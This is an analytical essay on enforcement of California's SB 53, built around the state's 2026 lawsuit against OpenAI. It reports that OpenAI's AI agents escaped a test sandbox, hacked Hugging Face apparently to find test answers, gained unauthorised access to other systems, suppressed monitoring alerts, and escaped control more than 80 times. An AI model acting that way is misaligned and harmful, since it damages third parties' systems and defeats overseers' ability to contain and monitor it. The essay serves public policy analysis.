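A developer that loses the fight over a law can still hope that nobody enforces it. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and that November the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a cyberattack that its AI agents had carried out in July. He sued less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, sooner than one would expect if enforcement were lax. But he relied on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which would have applied to OpenAI even without SB 53.

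### Why laws go unenforced

Attention usually fades after a bill passes. Legislators vote on a known date with both sides watching, but enforcement consists of small decisions made over years. Many are decisions not to act, such as not sending a warning letter, and reporters seldom hear about them. These are the conditions for what Culpepper calls quiet politics, which favours companies.

An enforcer also has to find out about violations. A frontier developer tests its models on its own computers, so often only its staff know what happened, whereas a factory's neighbours can see its smoke. SB 53 relies on the developer to report incidents and on employees to report them if it does not.

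Enforcement costs money too. New York did not announce its AI office's first full-time employee until September 2026. An attorney general already has a large staff, but the same lawyers handle fraud and unsafe products, so an AI case takes them away from other work. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists eight lawyers besides Bonta. At a hypothetical $250,000 a year each, those eight would cost the state $2 million a year, twice the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. States don't sue to make a profit, but officials with limited budgets will notice when winning a case costs more than it brings in.

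### The deterrence condition

The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), treated the decision to break a law as a calculation. Let *q* be the chance that a violator ends up paying a penalty, *P* the size of the penalty, and *B* what the violator gains by breaking the rule. The rule deters the violation if:

*q* × *P* > *B*

A violator is less likely to pay a fine than to be caught, because the state may not sue or may lose if it does. Suppose the state learns of half of all violations, sues over half of those, and wins half of its suits. A violator then has a one-in-eight chance of paying, so a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $125,000.

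SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. The Business Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's unaudited revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*). At $40 billion a year, the maximum fine for one violation equals about 13 minutes of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover would equal about 11 days.

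Whether a fine deters a developer depends on what the developer gains from the violation, not on the developer's size. A developer that skipped the paperwork would save about half a million dollars in the first year, by Rinehart's highest estimate. Anyone can check whether a framework is on a company's website, so the state would almost certainly notice if it were missing. A $1 million fine is therefore large enough to make developers publish one.

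The fine is much too small to enforce expensive duties that outsiders can't observe. In the earlier example, a company with revenue of $20 billion postponed about $167 million of sales by delaying a new model for a month. If it could avoid the delay by skipping tests that its framework promised, with a one-in-eight chance of punishment, only a penalty above $1.3 billion would deter it. The company would recover some of the postponed sales later, so its real gain is smaller, but even a tenth of $167 million is far more than the fine. The state could try to count many violations, though a court might treat one skipped set of tests as a single breach.

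### What a lawsuit costs besides the fine

A court can order a company to change how it works, which may cost the company far more than a penalty. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Bonta's suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. OpenAI has said that its new safeguards caused expensive delays, and a court order would prevent it from relaxing them if a competitor got ahead.

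A lawsuit also lets the state demand internal documents and question executives under oath, a process called discovery. Others can use whatever becomes public. When Elon Musk's case against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came to trial in 2026, the evidence led a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups to write to Bonta. According to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), they asked him to revisit the deal that had let OpenAI finish converting into a for-profit company.

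A lawsuit can cost a company more if it comes shortly before a share listing, because a company that sells shares to the public has to tell investors about major lawsuits. In June 2026 Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman over harm to users of ChatGPT. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* noted that the company was expected to file for a listing within weeks. If a suit lowered the value of a $500 billion company by 0.1 per cent, its owners would lose $500 million, which is 500 times SB 53's maximum fine.

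Given these costs, the 13-minute comparison seems to understate the effect of lawsuits in general. But a developer faces most of the costs only if a prosecutor decides to sue, so they do little to enforce duties that no prosecutor is monitoring.

### SB 53 in its first year

Developers send incident reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which mainly prepares for and responds to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. The office had not supervised AI companies before SB 53, and it cannot fine them, because only the Attorney General can sue under the law. The reports are not public, and the office's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027, so outsiders do not yet know how many reports it has received or whether its staff can tell a serious incident from a trivial one.

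OpenAI probably did not have to report the July attack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion looks narrower than that. Like New York's law, SB 53 also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, except in a test designed to provoke the deception. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive it, so a prosecutor could argue that the duty to report applied. The prosecutor would have to prove both the deception and a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

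Wiener told KQED that he still considered the law strong but that the work was not finished. More incidents would have counted if the September 2025 amendments had kept the July draft's reporting rules.

A dispute earlier in the year tested developers' duty to follow their own frameworks. In February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman described as the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in the company's framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed the release broke OpenAI's own safety commitments and therefore California law. OpenAI disputed this reading of the framework, maintaining that the safeguards in question were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex could do. It said it was confident it had complied.

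Bonta does not appear to have brought a case over the complaint. That could mean OpenAI was right, or that his office did not think a dispute over one ambiguous sentence was worth pursuing for at most $1 million. Either way, OpenAI had an advantage because it had written the sentence. NYU Stern warned that vague promises are hard to audit, and they are also hard for prosecutors to enforce.

### The attack on Hugging Face

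In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in a supposedly isolated environment, with their usual safety filters off. The agents escaped to the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI says they were looking for the answers to the test. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved about 700 agents.

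Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests days later and disclosed this on 21 July.

California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says his department was also monitoring whether the rest of the AI industry was complying with California law. On 16 November he sued the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls this the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks.

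### What the state alleges

No court has ruled on any of the state's claims. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively, removed their protections during tests, and told the public that it was testing them under strict control. It says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also describes later discoveries that agents had entered code databases, public websites and foreign government systems that held health information. Agents also allegedly obtained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

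OpenAI told the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". These incidents are the losses of control that OpenAI reported, which were not necessarily similar attacks and may vary greatly in seriousness.

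The state learned the number because it had the power to ask for it, which shows that an enforcer can overcome part of the information problem, though the state did not overcome all of it. The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering the subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the allegation that the company withheld details about "the full universe of incidents".

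Bonta claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading people about its safety measures and letting agents enter other organisations' systems. He also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning an activity that unreasonably harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the possible harm to everyone who uses the internet outweighs the social value of unsafe tests.

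The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation, and the state is seeking that penalty from each defendant, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. The table shows maximums rather than predictions, and the number of misled users is hypothetical.

| What the court counts | Number | Maximum for both defendants | Equivalent in revenue at $40 billion a year |
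|---|---|---|---|
| Losses of control OpenAI reported | 80 | $400,000 | 5 minutes |
| Automated actions in the Hugging Face attack | 17,000 | $85 million | 19 hours |
| Misled users in California | 1 million | $5 billion | Six and a half weeks |

A court would probably not treat every automated action as a separate business practice. But California judges have counted misleading communications one by one. In 2020 a San Diego judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $344 million under this law and a related advertising law over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. An appeals court reduced the sum to $302 million.

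The nuisance claim is less predictable. OpenAI can argue that the agents harmed particular organisations, not the public, and that a future attack is only a possibility. In California's best-known precedent, a case that Santa Clara County began in 2000, makers of lead paint settled for $305 million in 2019. A nuisance claim can therefore succeed against a whole industry, but it may take much longer than a generation of AI models lasts.

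### Why the case does not rest on SB 53

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law (section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code) and section 3494 of the Civil Code, on nuisance. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) put developers' duties in a separate chapter that begins at section 22757.10, and neither of the state's two claims is brought directly under that chapter. The state could still argue that a breach of SB 53 violated the Unfair Competition Law, which covers practices that are unlawful under other statutes.

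The simplest explanation for Bonta's choice of older laws is that they offer more remedies. SB 53's penalty clause provides for fines. The older laws also let him seek any profits OpenAI gained from the alleged misconduct and a court order to make testing safer.

Claims under the Unfair Competition Law also fit the facts better than claims under SB 53, which is about risks of mass casualties or $1 billion of damage. The Hugging Face attack caused nothing close to that. With an unfair competition claim, Bonta can argue that OpenAI's statements about monitoring were misleading without having to prove that a catastrophe was likely.

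A claim under SB 53 would still have had some chance of success. According to the law firm O'Melveny, a large developer's framework must describe internal governance that ensures the company carries out its policies. The complaint accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its "own internal policies". If the published framework contains the same policies, the state may be able to argue that OpenAI violated its framework too. Discovery could produce the necessary records, and Bonta could then ask to amend the complaint.

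The suit supports Dickinson's argument that courts applying general law can control technology companies without special AI rules. A prosecutor used laws that long predate frontier AI and that no developer's lobbyist helped draft. But he could use them only after an attack. His deception claim also depends on OpenAI having made public promises, and a developer with no legal duty to publish anything could protect itself by promising less. SB 53 makes that harder by requiring large developers to describe their safeguards. It may therefore be more useful for providing evidence for other claims than for imposing fines.

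### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, complained that the state seemed to be singling out his company for a problem that all the major developers had found. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he said the company's response to the attack included publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening safeguards and creating a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. He said OpenAI would keep working with Bonta's office and help develop industry-wide safety standards.

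Pusateri is right that other developers have had similar problems. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their systems broke into places they should not have. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests. It is fair to ask whether California is treating developers equally, but a company is not usually innocent because its competitors did the same thing. Bonta had also said in late September that his team was "looking very closely" at Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*), so OpenAI may simply be the first defendant.

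OpenAI's better argument is that if a state sues the developer that reveals most, others may reveal less. The complaint draws on the company's own reports, including its admission in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. But Reuters found that AI companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers discovered them. California also says that OpenAI withheld most of what investigators asked for.

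A broad legal duty to report would largely solve this problem, because honest developers would no longer be volunteering evidence against themselves. SB 53's duty is too narrow, and it probably didn't cover most of the 80 incidents unless somebody was hurt or a model deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes.

### Other enforcers

OpenAI also faces several other state and federal authorities. The entry for the FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, comes from Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

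| Enforcer | Subject | Action |
|---|---|---|
| California | Unsafe testing and cyberattacks | Lawsuit, November 2026 |
| Florida | Harm to ChatGPT users | Lawsuit, June 2026 |
| Bipartisan group of eight states | Harm to ChatGPT users | Lawsuits, October 2026 |
| Several other attorneys general | Breaches involving OpenAI's models | Investigations |
| FTC | Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers | Industry-wide inquiry, confirmed in September 2026 |

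The FTC is examining the whole industry, so OpenAI's complaint about being singled out doesn't apply to its inquiry. The agency can also act against deceptive practices nationwide. But the president appoints its commissioners, and President Trump has promised not to stifle AI. In July the FTC proposed to argue that federal law already overrides some state AI laws. An inquiry can also end without a public result, whereas California has filed its accusations in open court.

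State attorneys general pressed OpenAI about safety before any frontier law took effect. In 2025 a multistate group wrote to AI companies about protecting children. Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathleen Jennings, then met OpenAI and sent its board a separate letter. Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?* reports that they urged the board to "amplify safety" and reminded it that OpenAI's plan to restructure was "subject to review". OpenAI was a Delaware non-profit with its headquarters in California, so it needed both attorneys general to accept the plan. That gave their letter more force than most such letters have, but only until the restructuring was complete.

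Having many enforcers makes it harder for the industry to arrange lax enforcement, because a developer that befriended one attorney general would still have to worry about the others. However, this protection comes from general consumer law, which every state has, and does not extend to SB 53, which only California's Attorney General can enforce.

### An elected prosecutor and a visible victim

Most states elect their attorney general, and many of those officials later run for governor or senator. An attorney general who sues OpenAI gets the credit personally, even though the benefit of a safer testing environment is spread across everyone who uses the internet. He therefore has a reason to act for people who have not organised, and his paid staff lets him be the advocate in Wilson's theory without first raising money.

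Bonta promoted the case publicly. His office announced it under the title *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). At his press conference he compared AI to cars and toys, which nobody may build or test without proper safeguards if they can hurt people. In his newsletter the following weekend he wrote that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). This publicity does not show that the case is weak or that he brought it for votes. He sued thirteen days after the midterms, and a politician interested only in that election would have sued earlier.

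Hugging Face mattered just as much. Safety rules normally protect people who never learn they were in danger, but this attack had an identifiable victim, with security staff and a chief executive who could describe it on television. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the chief executive, Clément Delangue, told *Face the Nation* on 2 August that the attack had felt "very weird and unprecedented". The state also needed someone to discover the attack, and OpenAI says it learned of it from Hugging Face. If the agents had attacked a small company that never noticed, Bonta might have had no case to bring.

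The lawsuits over ChatGPT follow the same pattern. They concern alleged harm to teenagers and other users, and a jury can understand a family's grief far more easily than a probability of catastrophe. The Florida Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI and Altman of ignoring repeated warnings and facilitating self-harm and violence.

A prosecutor who wants attention will choose cases of this kind. The prediction of lax enforcement therefore looks wrong for visible harm, but it may still be right for breaches of safety frameworks. OpenAI's two disputes in 2026 illustrate the difference. The Midas Project's complaint concerned a possible violation of SB 53 with no victim, and it led to no known case. The Hugging Face attack led to a lawsuit even though it may not have violated SB 53. Two disputes are a small sample, and the stronger evidence in July could also explain the different outcomes.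 But lax enforcement of safety frameworks would matter, because a law meant to prevent catastrophes has to work before there is a victim.

### The pull of the state budget

California also has a strong financial reason to treat AI companies gently. The state's AI-related companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, according to an August report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. Half of it was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn a projected state deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus.

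California benefits from these companies mostly by taxing the people who grow rich from them. Its top income tax rate, 13.3 per cent, applies to profits from selling shares. If employees and investors living in California made $10 billion from selling their shares, the state could collect up to $1.3 billion. The state would lose much of that if they or the company moved away, and no fine under SB 53 would come close to replacing it.

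This incentive affects the governor and the legislature more than Bonta. Voters elect him separately, and he does not have to balance the state budget, although the legislature sets his department's budget. He still has some interest in keeping the industry in California. When he let OpenAI restructure in 2025, he presented its commitment to stay in the state as one of the benefits of the deal.

He sued anyway, so dependence on AI investment did not prevent enforcement even where that dependence should have been strongest. It may still have influenced what he asked for. The suit seeks safer testing and the surrender of profits from unsafe practices, not an end to OpenAI's development of advanced models. But these requests are also sensible on the merits, so they do not prove that money influenced him.

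A settlement would be a better test of the theory. Both sides have reasons to settle, since OpenAI would avoid discovery and the state would protect its revenue. If OpenAI pays a fine and promises to do what it already does, the result will resemble the weak enforcement the theory predicts. An order that lets independent experts inspect OpenAI's testing would go further than anything SB 53 requires.
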